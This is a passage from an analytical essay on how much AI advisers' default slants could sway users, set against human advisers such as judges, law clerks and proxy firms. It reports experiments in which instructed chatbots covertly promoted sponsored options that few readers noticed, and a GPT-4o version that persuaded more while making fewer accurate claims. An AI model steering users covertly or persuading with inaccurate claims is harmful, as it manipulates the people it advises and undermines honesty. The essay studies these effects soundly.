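The labels showed readers which books the chatbot was promoting, yet the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. A sponsored book can be a good book, so accepting one was not a mistake in the way that choosing the worse fund was. But the result makes it hard to argue that investors would have resisted the bank's chatbot if they had known which fund it was promoting.

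Sceptics can point to the second row, where putting sponsored books first in a chat, without arguing for them, had no clear effect compared with a search page. They can also point out that most readers cared little about the choice. When Salvi and colleagues offered a dollar in exchange for the book, more than 60% in every group took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Before the researchers told readers about the persuasion, those whom the chatbot had persuaded were no more eager to give up their book than the others. After they were told, about 5% of readers changed their minds and took the money.

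The hidden persuasion in the last row is probably the closest to a slanted default, because a slanted adviser doesn't usually announce that it is selling something. It still raised the choice of sponsored books by about 14 pp compared with neutral descriptions, and only 15% of readers reported noticing any bias. Across the persuading chatbots, readers chose sponsored books most often when the chatbot had added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. In the Senate aide's memo, this would mean a full paragraph on the pandemic preparedness bill and one dull line on each of its rivals. The analogy is limited because the companies' models did this on instruction, and without that instruction they described sponsored and other books alike. GPT-5 mini also identified the better fund in 99% of 1,000 tests when Greubel and colleagues simply asked it which was best. These two experiments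 show that slanted advice can sway people, but they don't show that models are slanted by default.

### Do people follow advice outside the laboratory?

The decisions that matter most to people are hard to stage in an experiment, so researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, asked people whether they had followed an AI's advice in their own lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then a popular OpenAI model. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

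In the control group, who talked to a chatbot about hobbies, 59.5% also reported following its suggestions. That chatbot had not been asked to counsel anyone, but it still made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. Taken alone as a measure of AI influence, the 75.6% therefore includes many people who would report following almost any friendly suggestion. The difference of 16 percentage points between the groups shows that people more readily report following advice about a problem than advice about a hobby. It does not measure the effect of AI advice on behaviour, because both groups received some.

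Participants also reported their own behaviour, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that they may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Someone who had already decided to see a doctor could also truthfully say that they followed advice to see one. To learn how much advice changes what people do, researchers would have to vary the advice at random, for example by having the chatbot favour staying in a job with some people and leaving with others, and then check who left.

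Two other results give critics stronger support. People followed surprising advice somewhat more often than unsurprising advice, which would be odd if they were only reporting what they had already planned to do. They also did not become clearly more cautious as the stakes rose. AI graders rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the recommended action was, and more than 60% of people reported following advice even where the ratings were high. Both results are correlations, and most of the conversations concerned fairly minor matters. The trial does give one clean causal estimate. The researchers decided at random whether the chatbot had the person's questionnaire answers and personal details, and having them raised the share who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

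### What do judges, officials and clinicians do?

Professionals had algorithmic advice long before chatbots, and they often depart from it. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied judges in Virginia who saw a score predicting whether a convicted person would reoffend. High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones. But the judges seemed to use the scores less over time, and they were consistently lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. The judges recognised that the advice leaned against young defendants, which conflicted with their own aims, and they corrected for it.

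Overrides are often poorly chosen. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of judges making bail decisions did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked.

The accuracy of overrides determines how much of a slant they remove. Suppose an adviser makes 1,000 recommendations and its slant has changed 100 of them, all in favour of one kind of option. If officials override 30% of all recommendations without regard to the slant, they overturn 30 of the slanted recommendations and 270 that the slant had not affected. This removes only 30% of the developer's influence. Officials who could recognise the slant could remove it completely by overriding just the 100 slanted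 recommendations.

Officials might also override mainly the advice that conflicts with their prejudices, which would let a slant survive among officials who already share it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested this in the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In one experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. But the pattern disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants. They ran this second test shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, officials can learn to watch for a bias, at least once it has been widely publicized.

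Doctors have deferred to AI both too much and too little, despite their professional training. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced ones from 82% to 46%. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), 50 doctors worked through difficult cases, some with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Those with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The radiologists saw a suggestion for every image, whereas the doctors using GPT-4 had to decide what to ask and what to take from a long reply.

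The judges in Virginia could correct for how the score treated young people because it conflicted with a principle they already held. An aide can likewise correct for an adviser's preference when the adviser is open about why it raised the pandemic bill. If the adviser expresses that preference only by describing the other bills less warmly, the aide has no specific recommendation to override.

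## How large are measured persuasion effects, and do they apply to defaults?

Sceptics can reply that a slant too subtle to override is probably also too weak to influence the aide much. Political scientists have spent decades measuring attempts to change people's minds, and many, including very expensive ones, achieved little or nothing.

### Why sceptics expect small effects

In a typical campaign experiment, canvassers contact a random selection of voters, and researchers compare their choices with those of voters who weren't contacted. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 field experiments and found that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate. They then ran nine more experiments, which gave them about ten times as much evidence on personal contact, and the average effect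 was again zero.

Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns persuaded voters in only two rare circumstances. Campaigns that contacted voters long before election day and measured the effect immediately did move them, but the effect decayed. Campaigns also had some success when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. Their summary for campaigners, *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, reports that one organisation used early experiments to decide whom to talk to and gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state.

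Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, apply this research to AI and argue that commentators have overestimated its influence on elections. They note that the 2024 US election cycle cost more than $15 billion, although good studies keep finding that political advertising has little effect. In one experiment they cite, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal impact. In another, researchers removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout, polarisation or opinions of the candidates. Simon and Altay's explanation is that voters already have party loyalties and identities, and that new information usually changes people's views only slightly.

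These findings apply less well to an AI adviser than to an advert. Voters have heard about both presidential candidates for months before a canvasser arrives, so the experiment measures the effect of adding one message to thousands. A Senate aide may have heard almost nothing about the seventh health bill on the list. The aide also asked for the advice, whereas few voters ask to be canvassed. Simon and Altay accept that people change their beliefs quickly when they trust the source. Their examples include the death of Queen Elizabeth II and unintuitive findings in physics, which people accept from journalists and scientists who have shown competence. An adviser that has proved reliable on questions the aide can check may be more like those sources than like a campaign.

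After the first large AI experiments, Felix Simon returned to the subject in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*. He agrees that chatbots can change opinions but doubts that this will swing elections. Researchers paid the participants to talk to the chatbots, he notes, while in ordinary life attention is scarce and people find reasons to discount what they dislike. The objection about attention is a good one against a campaign that has to find an audience, but weaker against a developer, since people open the chatbot themselves, though most do so to ask about something other than politics.

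### What happens when an AI argues a case?

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, led three of the largest experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

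In Hackenburg's experiment, reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, two OpenAI models, moved participants by about 7 points. A conversation with the same models moved them by about 10, which is 41% more for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. Argyle (2025) and co-authors had GPT-4 argue with Americans about immigration and school policy. In that study, however, neither conversation nor tailored messages worked better than a single basic argument, as Petrova (2026) reports in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*. Hackenburg's experiment was far larger and could detect smaller differences, so it probably deserves more weight. Whether or not conversation persuades more, a single written answer of the kind chatbots often give can shift opinions.

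The 2025 experiments also tested what makes a model persuasive:

| Change | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 pp |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | +0.4 pp |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | +2.3 pp |
| A later version of GPT-4o, compared with an earlier one of the same size | +3.5 pp |

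The last row matters most for developer influence. The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in their post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes how a model answers. The version OpenAI released in March 2025 was considerably more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Nothing in the experiment indicates that OpenAI wanted a more persuasive model. Still, the company's ordinary decisions about how the model should answer had a larger effect on persuasion than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

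These studies measured effects on opinions about policies, which move more easily than votes. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the 2025 experiments and on a study by Lin and colleagues, puts the typical shift on a policy issue at roughly 10 points. Lin's team had chatbots argue for candidates in conversations with more than 5,800 people during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The effects on opinions of candidates were several points smaller than those on policy issues, and less consistent. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points. Older research on campaigns likewise found that people's minds are hardest to change about candidates in general elections.

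### Are ten points a lot?

Human persuaders provide a useful yardstick. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched participants with either an AI or a human, without telling them which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had each typically held about 10,000 conversations on the job. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average shift in opinion across 16,088 conversations, compared with people who chatted to an AI about something non-political:

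| Persuader | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp |
| AI models | about 12.9 pp |

None of the human persuaders clearly beat the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. The AI's lead seems to have come from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

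Sceptics can point out that much of this effect faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the expert study, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 re-rated the policies. The effect of a single conversation with the AI, the most persuasive adviser yet tested, had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and may have been zero.

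How much the fading of a persuasion effect matters depends on how soon the person makes the decision. A voter who talks to a chatbot in March doesn't vote until November, but an aide who asks for advice on a memo usually finishes it that afternoon, when the effect is close to its peak. The memo stays the same even if the aide's enthusiasm for the pandemic bill fades within a month.

### From opinions to actions

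Sceptics can also doubt whether a changed opinion rating is good evidence of changed behaviour, because changing a rating takes no effort. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive emails from the campaign. People could drop out at any point, and only completed signatures counted. A persuasive conversation with an AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a conversation on a neutral subject.

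But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across models and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, and neither is distinguishable from zero. With only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, telling the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst of eight ways to get signatures.

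The researchers explain this by distinguishing persuasion from mobilisation. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who did. Supporters may need only a prompt to act, not a stronger opinion. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a separate experiment with 1,968 people, is consistent with this, at least judging by its title.

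This complicates the sceptics' reply, because a small effect on opinions doesn't guarantee a small effect on decisions. An aide may have already thought well of the pandemic preparedness bill and left it out of the memo because nobody asked about it. An adviser that mentions the bill and offers to draft the paragraph could change the memo without changing the aide's opinion. But signing a petition is easy, and so is giving away part of a £1 bonus, which people were asked to do in the expert study's last experiment. We don't know how people would respond if an action demanded much more effort or sacrifice.

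### Why instructed persuasion may overstate the effect of a default

All three of Hackenburg's projects measured instructed persuasion, and a default differs from it in ways that mostly make the default weaker.

A default usually doesn't direct an AI to argue for a particular position, and experiments on charitable giving show how much this can matter. In the expert study, an AI instructed to raise money for Save the Children increased donations by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. When Maier and colleagues had ChatGPT simply advise people on a gift to charity, donations didn't detectably change. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models, charities and sums of money, but the instruction to raise money is the most obvious reason for the gap.

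The weight of advice, w, allows a rough conversion from measured persuasion effects to the effects of defaults. Suppose people start at 50, the middle of the scale, and treat the AI's case as advice to move to 100. A shift of 12.9 points out of 50 gives a w of roughly 0.26. At that weight, a default that slants advice by 10 points instead of 50 would move people 2.6 points. This estimate assumes that people weigh moderate and extreme advice equally, which may well be wrong. People who find an extreme case less credible would give a moderate one more weight.

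Counting claims gives a similar figure. In the 2025 experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. If the adviser's default adds three claims about the pandemic bill to a long answer about a dozen bills, the effect would be about 1 point. Early claims seem to count for more than late ones, since in the later study the AI limited to 12 claims still moved people by nearly 10 points. At that rate, about 0.8 points per claim, three claims would add about 2.4 points. These figures are associations across different versions of the AI, so they can show only that a default probably moves people by a few points in one conversation, not by thirteen.

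The people in the experiments had also agreed to a discussion, and researchers paid them to take part. The typical conversation in the expert study lasted 14 minutes and kept to a single issue. Someone who wants help with a memo has not agreed to discuss pandemics and can skip a paragraph about them. Hackenburg's group acknowledges this problem in each of its papers and says the conditions that made the AI most persuasive are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

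A common objection, that participants might have changed their ratings only to please the researchers, is less convincing. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, it is hard to see why people who did so would still give a changed rating five to ten months later. They would also have had to be more eager to please after talking to an AI than after talking to a human, even though they didn't know which it was.

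### Why it may understate the effect

A single conversation is also a poor model of someone who consults the same adviser every week. Suppose each conversation pushes a person by p points, and 40% of any accumulated push remains a month later, as in the 2025 experiments. With one conversation a month, the total push just after each conversation settles at

p + 0.4p + 0.16p + … = p / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7p

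If p is 2.6 points, the person ends up about 4.3 points from where they would otherwise be. More frequent conversations would raise the total. The assumption that the twentieth conversation has as much effect as the first favors critics, because people have probably heard most of the arguments by then. Nobody has run the experiment that would settle the matter, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it among the priorities for future research.

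Simon and Altay answer the worry about repetition by saying that 754 adverts had almost no effect. They add that repeating a false claim in the laboratory makes people more likely to believe it, but that this effect disappears when people distrust the source. Their argument applies to AI advisers only if people see them roughly as they see political adverts, and the evidence suggests that they don't. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research by Tormala and Lu, who found that people were more receptive to opposing messages when told that an AI had written them. People saw the AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a human writer. Participants in the expert study did not know when they were talking to an AI, so the 12.9 points don't include any such advantage.

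The experiments also have every participant rate a statement that the researchers chose. This makes the results easy to measure, but it leaves out an adviser's influence on what people consider. If the adviser never mentions a bill, the aide's opinion of that bill doesn't change, so an opinion survey would record no influence.

Hackenburg and colleagues say developers could also gain influence through the positions their models will and will not argue for. If a chatbot wrote freely for one campaign and hedged for another, it would help the first more, even if both had equal access to it. Refusals and hedging of this kind are also defaults. An experiment that tells the AI to argue for a randomly assigned position overrides these defaults, so it can't measure their effect.

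### What do slanted assistants do without arguing openly?

Some researchers have come closer to testing defaults by building assistants that lean one way while still answering the user's questions. A team at the University of Washington tested biased versions of ChatGPT on 299 people, split almost evenly between Republicans and Democrats. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* reports that the team asked participants about obscure political subjects, such as unilateralism in foreign policy and covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. A few messages were enough to shift participants' views. UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025) reports that the chatbots often swayed people by changing how they framed a topic.

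Because the topics were obscure, these results are hard to apply to elections, where most people already have opinions. They are easier to apply to officials and their staff, who have to take positions on many things they have never thought about. But the researchers made the chatbots explicitly biased, and the defaults of commercial chatbots are usually subtler.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbot influence without open partisanship or misinformation. In the study, 336 people decided whether to alter American defence spending, using either a neutral chatbot or one that framed the issue around particular values. The researchers controlled the content so that the chatbots differed in framing. People who used the value-framed chatbots changed their budgets significantly more than those who used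 the neutral one. This is good evidence that a slant can affect a decision without false claims or an open recommendation, although the study covered only one policy and nobody's real budget depended on it.

Karell's study of history summaries comes closest to testing a true default, because nobody had told the chatbot to slant its answers. Dolan (2026) reports in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that the questions were neutral too. The answers were accurate, so fact-checking would not have caught the slant, which came from the facts the chatbot chose and how it presented them. The effects were modest, as the rough conversions from instructed persuasion would suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two other studies, by Potter and colleagues (2024) and by Yousefi and Madsen (2026), as evidence that ordinary political exchanges with chatbots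 can shift people's views.

A slant that people notice is easier to correct, but few of Salvi and colleagues' readers noticed covert promotion, and people in the expert study did no better at spotting falsehoods. Their answers about whether their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. If people cannot spot false statements, they are unlikely to be better at noticing a slant in an accurate summary.

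### How many decisions would a few points change?

Small shifts in opinion can change a fair number of decisions when many people are close to undecided. Suppose each person in a large group says yes to a measure if their support for it exceeds some threshold. Their support follows a bell curve centred on that threshold, with a standard deviation of 20 points, so about two-thirds of them lie within 20 points of it. If the adviser's slant raises everyone's support by 4 points, the share who say yes rises from 50% to about 58%.

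The only people who change their decision are those who began less than 4 points below the threshold. Four points is 0.2 standard deviations, so their share is the area under the bell curve between 0 and 0.2 standard deviations from its centre:

Φ(0.2) − Φ(0) = 0.579 − 0.500 = 0.079

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its centre. About 8% of decisions change, all in the same direction. In the earlier example of 1,000 Senate aides, a 4-point push changed only 4% of the memos because the aides were spread evenly over 100 points. The bell curve puts about twice as many near the cut-off.

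The result depends heavily on how evenly divided people are to begin with:

| Average support before the advice | Decisions changed by a 2-point shift | Decisions changed by a 4-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | 4.0% | 7.9% |
| 20 points below it | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 40 points below it | 0.6% | 1.3% |

Both sceptics and critics can find support in this table. Where nearly everyone has already decided, as strong partisans have in a presidential election, a shift of a few points changes almost nothing, and research on campaigns suggests that even a shift that small will be hard to achieve. Where opinion is split or people have no firm opinion, the same shift changes one decision in 25 or one in 12.

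The calculation assumes that everyone moves by the same amount. If people near the threshold are more persuadable than average, which seems likely because their views are the least settled, more decisions change than calculated. Fewer change if the shift comes mostly from firm opponents becoming slightly less firm. The calculation also assumes that the push lasts until the decision and that nobody corrects it, but a senator who reads the memo, for example, may take the pandemic bill back out.

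The petition experiments give reason to doubt another assumption, that decisions follow from opinions in this simple way. In the experiment with the larger effect on signing, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. By the same arithmetic, that should have raised signing by about 6 percentage points at most, but signing rose by 19.7 points. Most of the effect must have come from people who already supported the petition and needed a reason to act. For such decisions, a default that offers the next step could matter more than one that changes what people think.

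## Are human advisers already as alike as AI advisers?

Most of the persuasion experiments compared people who argued about an issue with an AI to people who talked about something else. A Senate aide without an AI adviser would have asked somebody, though, and sceptics reply that this somebody would have had a slant too. On this view, only the difference between the AI's influence and the human baseline is new:

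net influence = (w_AI × b_AI) − (w_human × b_human)

In the earlier example, the AI pushed the aide 4 points, but the net effect was only 0.8 points because the committee colleague would have pushed 3.2 points in the same direction. If the colleague had instead pushed 3.2 points against the bill, replacing the colleague with the AI would have moved the aide 7.2 points. The reply works only if human advisers lean in the same direction as the AI.

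For 1,000 aides, b_human is the average slant of all the colleagues they would have asked. If those colleagues' slants largely cancel out, the average is close to zero and nearly all of the AI's influence is net. Sceptics therefore have to show that human advisers share a slant and that AI advisers share it too. Human advisers come from a few schools, professions and firms, which is evidence for the first claim. The second is plausible because models are trained on a great deal of writing by such people, but it needs separate evidence.

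### What does a shared background do to advice?

Counting how many leaders and officials attended the same few universities is a poor way to measure how similar their advice is, since two graduates of the same law school can recommend opposite rulings. Law clerks are a better test because advising is their job. They are mostly recent law graduates who spend a year or so researching cases and drafting for an American judge. Bonica, Chilton and colleagues found that clerks are disproportionately liberal, although less so in the more prestigious clerkships, and that judges' ideology correlates strongly with that of the clerks they hire. Clerks share a profession and lean liberal on average, but those who advise conservative judges still tend to be more conservative than those who advise liberal judges.

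In *Legal Rasputins?* (2019), the same team, Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, tested whether clerks influence Supreme Court justices. They inferred clerks' politics from their political donations and used the timing of hiring to separate the clerks' effect from the justice's own views. They found that clerks had modest influence overall but substantial influence in cases that were close, high-profile or legally significant. They attribute this influence to persuasion rather than delegation. An earlier draft, *Do Law Clerks Influence Voting on the Supreme Court?* (2016), estimated that a justice casts about 4% more conservative votes in a term with their most conservative clerks than in a term with their most liberal ones.

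Human advisers therefore have some influence even on very expert decision-makers, and it seems to be largest in close cases, where a little influence can change the result. But because justices hire clerks who resemble them, the clerks' influence in different chambers partly cancels out.

Shared training can push many people's decisions in the same direction, so the effects don't cancel out. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) studied the Manne programme, an intensive economics course for judges that nearly half of the federal judiciary attended between 1976 and 1999. They compared each judge's decisions before and after the course. Judges of all backgrounds wanted to attend and places were first come, first served, so the results are unlikely to reflect only who chose to go. Ash and colleagues report that after the course, judges ruled against regulatory agencies more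 often, favoured laxer antitrust enforcement and imposed longer criminal sentences. The Intercept (2018) quotes the team's description of a "sharp and sudden increase" in votes against federal labour and environmental agencies.

An earlier draft by Ash and colleagues (2017) reported that after a Supreme Court ruling gave judges more discretion, those who had taken the course imposed sentences about 20% harsher, or 10 months longer. Judges who worked alongside them also began to use more economic language in their own opinions.

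The study shows an effect of training on decisions rather than on advice, because nobody was advising these judges when they ruled. An adviser with the same training would presumably pass on the same slant, but the study didn't test this. Sceptics can say the study shows that common slants were widespread long before chatbots, while critics can say that a single course tilted the decisions of a large part of the judiciary, which is roughly what they fear a few developers could do.

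The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which advises its member governments on economic policy, is an example of human advisers sharing an error in their advice. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office, found that the Fund gave few clear warnings in its monitoring of economies from 2004 to 2007. It blamed this partly on "a high degree of groupthink, intellectual capture" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Some Market Discipline for Economists*, 2011). According to VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama*, the Fund's views on the United States paralleled those of the Federal Reserve even when strains in the housing market were evident. The Cord's *IMF leaders debate global economic crisis* reports that Ruben Lamdany of the evaluation office asked how a thousand of the world's best minds could go so wrong.

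This is good evidence that many highly trained advisers can make the same mistake at once, but it doesn't show how much their advice mattered. If the Fund mostly told the Federal Reserve what it already believed, the slant may have changed American policy very little, just as a sycophantic chatbot may not change its user's plans. According to the evaluation, several prominent economists outside the Fund had given clear warnings, so governments had other human advice available.

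### Two firms that advise most large shareholders

Researchers have measured the influence of one group of human advisers, called proxy advisers, in much more detail. An investment fund may own shares in thousands of companies, each of which holds a yearly meeting with votes on directors, executive pay and proposals from other shareholders. Most funds can't research every vote, so they pay proxy advisers to study the proposals and recommend how to vote. The largest proxy adviser, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), has more than 1,500 institutional clients, which vote at 50,000 meetings around the world, according to *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (2026). Mondaq's *Will Curbs On Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* cites estimates that ISS and its main rival, Glass Lewis, have roughly 90% of the market.

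These human advisers also seem to have slants. According to *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025), their recommendations appear to be tilted towards what socially responsible investors want, although those investors are a fairly small share of their clients. *Proxy advisers have inherent incentive to create controversy, study shows* (2022) reports on work by the economists Nadya Malenko and Andrey Malenko, who argue that proxy advisers have an incentive to publicly oppose company management, but that this doesn't necessarily make their advice misleading.

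The long-running debate over whether ISS is as powerful as it looks resembles the one about AI advisers. ISS told regulators in 2012 that votes match its recommendations because many investors share its principles.

Choi, Fisch and Kahan (2010), in *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, tested this on about 16,000 board nominations from 2005 and 2006. When ISS advised investors to withhold their votes from a nominee, support was 20.3 percentage points lower than when ISS backed the nominee. They give four possible reasons for such a gap:

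1. Investors and ISS react separately to the same facts, such as a director's habit of missing board meetings.
2. ISS tells investors about a fact that matters to them, and they draw their own conclusion.
3. Investors picked ISS because they agree with its published policies, and would leave if those policies changed.
4. Investors follow the recommendation without having a view of their own.

Choi and colleagues count only the last as true causal power. That is too narrow for AI advisers, because a developer can influence an aide through the second. The adviser's defaults affect which facts about the pandemic bill the aide hears, and Choi and colleagues grant that an adviser has some power of this kind. The first involves no influence, and the third gives the adviser influence only as long as its clients approve.

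To remove the first reason, they adjusted for facts about the nominee and the company, including attendance, executive pay and share returns. The gap fell to 13.1 points for a typical nominee. They then compared institutions with individual shareholders, who rarely see ISS's advice. When ISS opposed a nominee, support fell by 17.7 points among institutions and 7.0 points among individuals. The 7.0 points presumably reflect problems that people could see without ISS, so they subtracted them. Institutions held 60% of the shares, which gives

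0.60 × (17.7 − 7.0) ≈ 6.4 percentage points of the total vote

They estimate that, overall, a recommendation against a nominee moves 6% to 10% of votes, well below the 20% or more that people usually claimed. But this estimate assumes that institutions would otherwise have voted like individuals, which may not be true.

### A better test of ISS's influence

Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen avoided this assumption in a study of "say-on-pay" votes, in which shareholders approve or reject executives' pay, usually without binding the company. In 2010 and 2011, ISS first checked whether a company's one-year and three-year shareholder returns were both below the median for its industry. If they were, ISS examined the pay more closely. A company just below this cutoff therefore got more scrutiny than a very similar company just above it.

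The chance of a negative recommendation rose from 10% just above the cutoff to 25% just below it, as Malenko (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, explains. If support also drops suddenly at that point, the extra negative recommendations are the likely cause, and their effect is

drop in support at the cutoff / rise in the chance of a negative recommendation

The estimated effect was 25 percentage points. Negative recommendations rose by 15 points at the cutoff, which implies that average support fell there by a little under 4 points. Malenko and Shen (2018) found no such drop in 2012, when ISS had stopped using the rule, or in votes on directors, to which the rule had never applied. Companies on either side of the cutoff also had similar pay and other characteristics.

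| | Choi and colleagues | Malenko and Shen |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Uncontested director elections, 2005–2006 | Say-on-pay, 2010–2011 |
| Comparison | Institutions and individual shareholders | Companies just above and below a cutoff |
| Gap in support before isolating ISS's effect | 20.3 pp | 23–25 pp |
| Estimated effect of a negative recommendation | 6–10 pp | 25 pp |

Some of the difference may be real, since investors could be more willing to follow advice on pay than on directors. But Malenko and Shen cite a study by Bach and Metzger (2015) that used another method and also found an effect of about 25 points for directors. Malenko and Shen's estimate is clearly more credible for pay votes near the cutoff, but it may not apply to companies far from the cutoff or to other kinds of proposal. A quarter of the vote is a lot, because companies tend to change their pay practices once more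 than about 20% of shareholders object.

Part of the 25 points may come from delegation rather than advice. A survey that Choi and colleagues mention found that 20% of public pension funds had given ISS or a similar firm complete authority over their votes. ISS also had more influence where many shareholders had small holdings or traded frequently, and so had little reason to do their own research.

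The influence of ISS on pay votes is evidence against the sceptical reply that influential advisers look more powerful than they are, and it should make us less confident that people will discount AI advisers. But it also supports another sceptical reply, because it shows that very concentrated human advice already had a large effect on decisions. An AI that replaced ISS would have to move more than a quarter of the vote to add any influence.

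### How alike are human advisers?

Likeness matters because unrelated errors cancel when many people decide, while shared errors do not. Suppose that N decisions each contain an error with variance σ², and that the errors in any two decisions have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). To get the variance of the average error, we add the N variances and the N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, then divide by N²:

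[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The term containing N shrinks as more people decide, but ρσ² stays the same. The table gives results for 1,000 decisions, each with a typical error of 10 points. The values of ρ are illustrative, not estimates for human or AI advisers.

| ρ | Variance of the average | Typical error of the average | Equivalent number of independent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
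| 0 | 0.001σ² | 0.3 points | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.051σ² | 2.3 points | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5005σ² | 7.1 points | 2 |

The middle row supports the sceptics. A correlation of only 0.05, which shared schooling or professional fashion could easily produce, reduces 1,000 decisions to the equivalent of 20 independent ones. Human advice never offered anything like 1,000 independent opinions. Critics can answer that raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.5 still triples the error that remains in the average, from 2 points to 7, and that the larger error matters much more.

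We can roughly estimate how alike proxy advisers are. Choi and colleagues compared the recommendations of four firms, including ISS and Glass Lewis, and found correlations of only 0.05 to 0.18 between pairs of firms. These figures understate how alike the firms were. ISS opposed 6.8% of nominees and Glass Lewis 18.8%, so even if Glass Lewis had opposed everyone ISS did, their correlation would have been at most about 0.56. The figures also measure correlation between recommendations rather than errors, and two good advisers will often agree because they are both right.

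Investors who follow the same firm's standard policy get identical advice, however. If ISS and Glass Lewis split the investors evenly and their recommendations have a correlation of 0.17, the average correlation between the advice that two randomly chosen investors receive is

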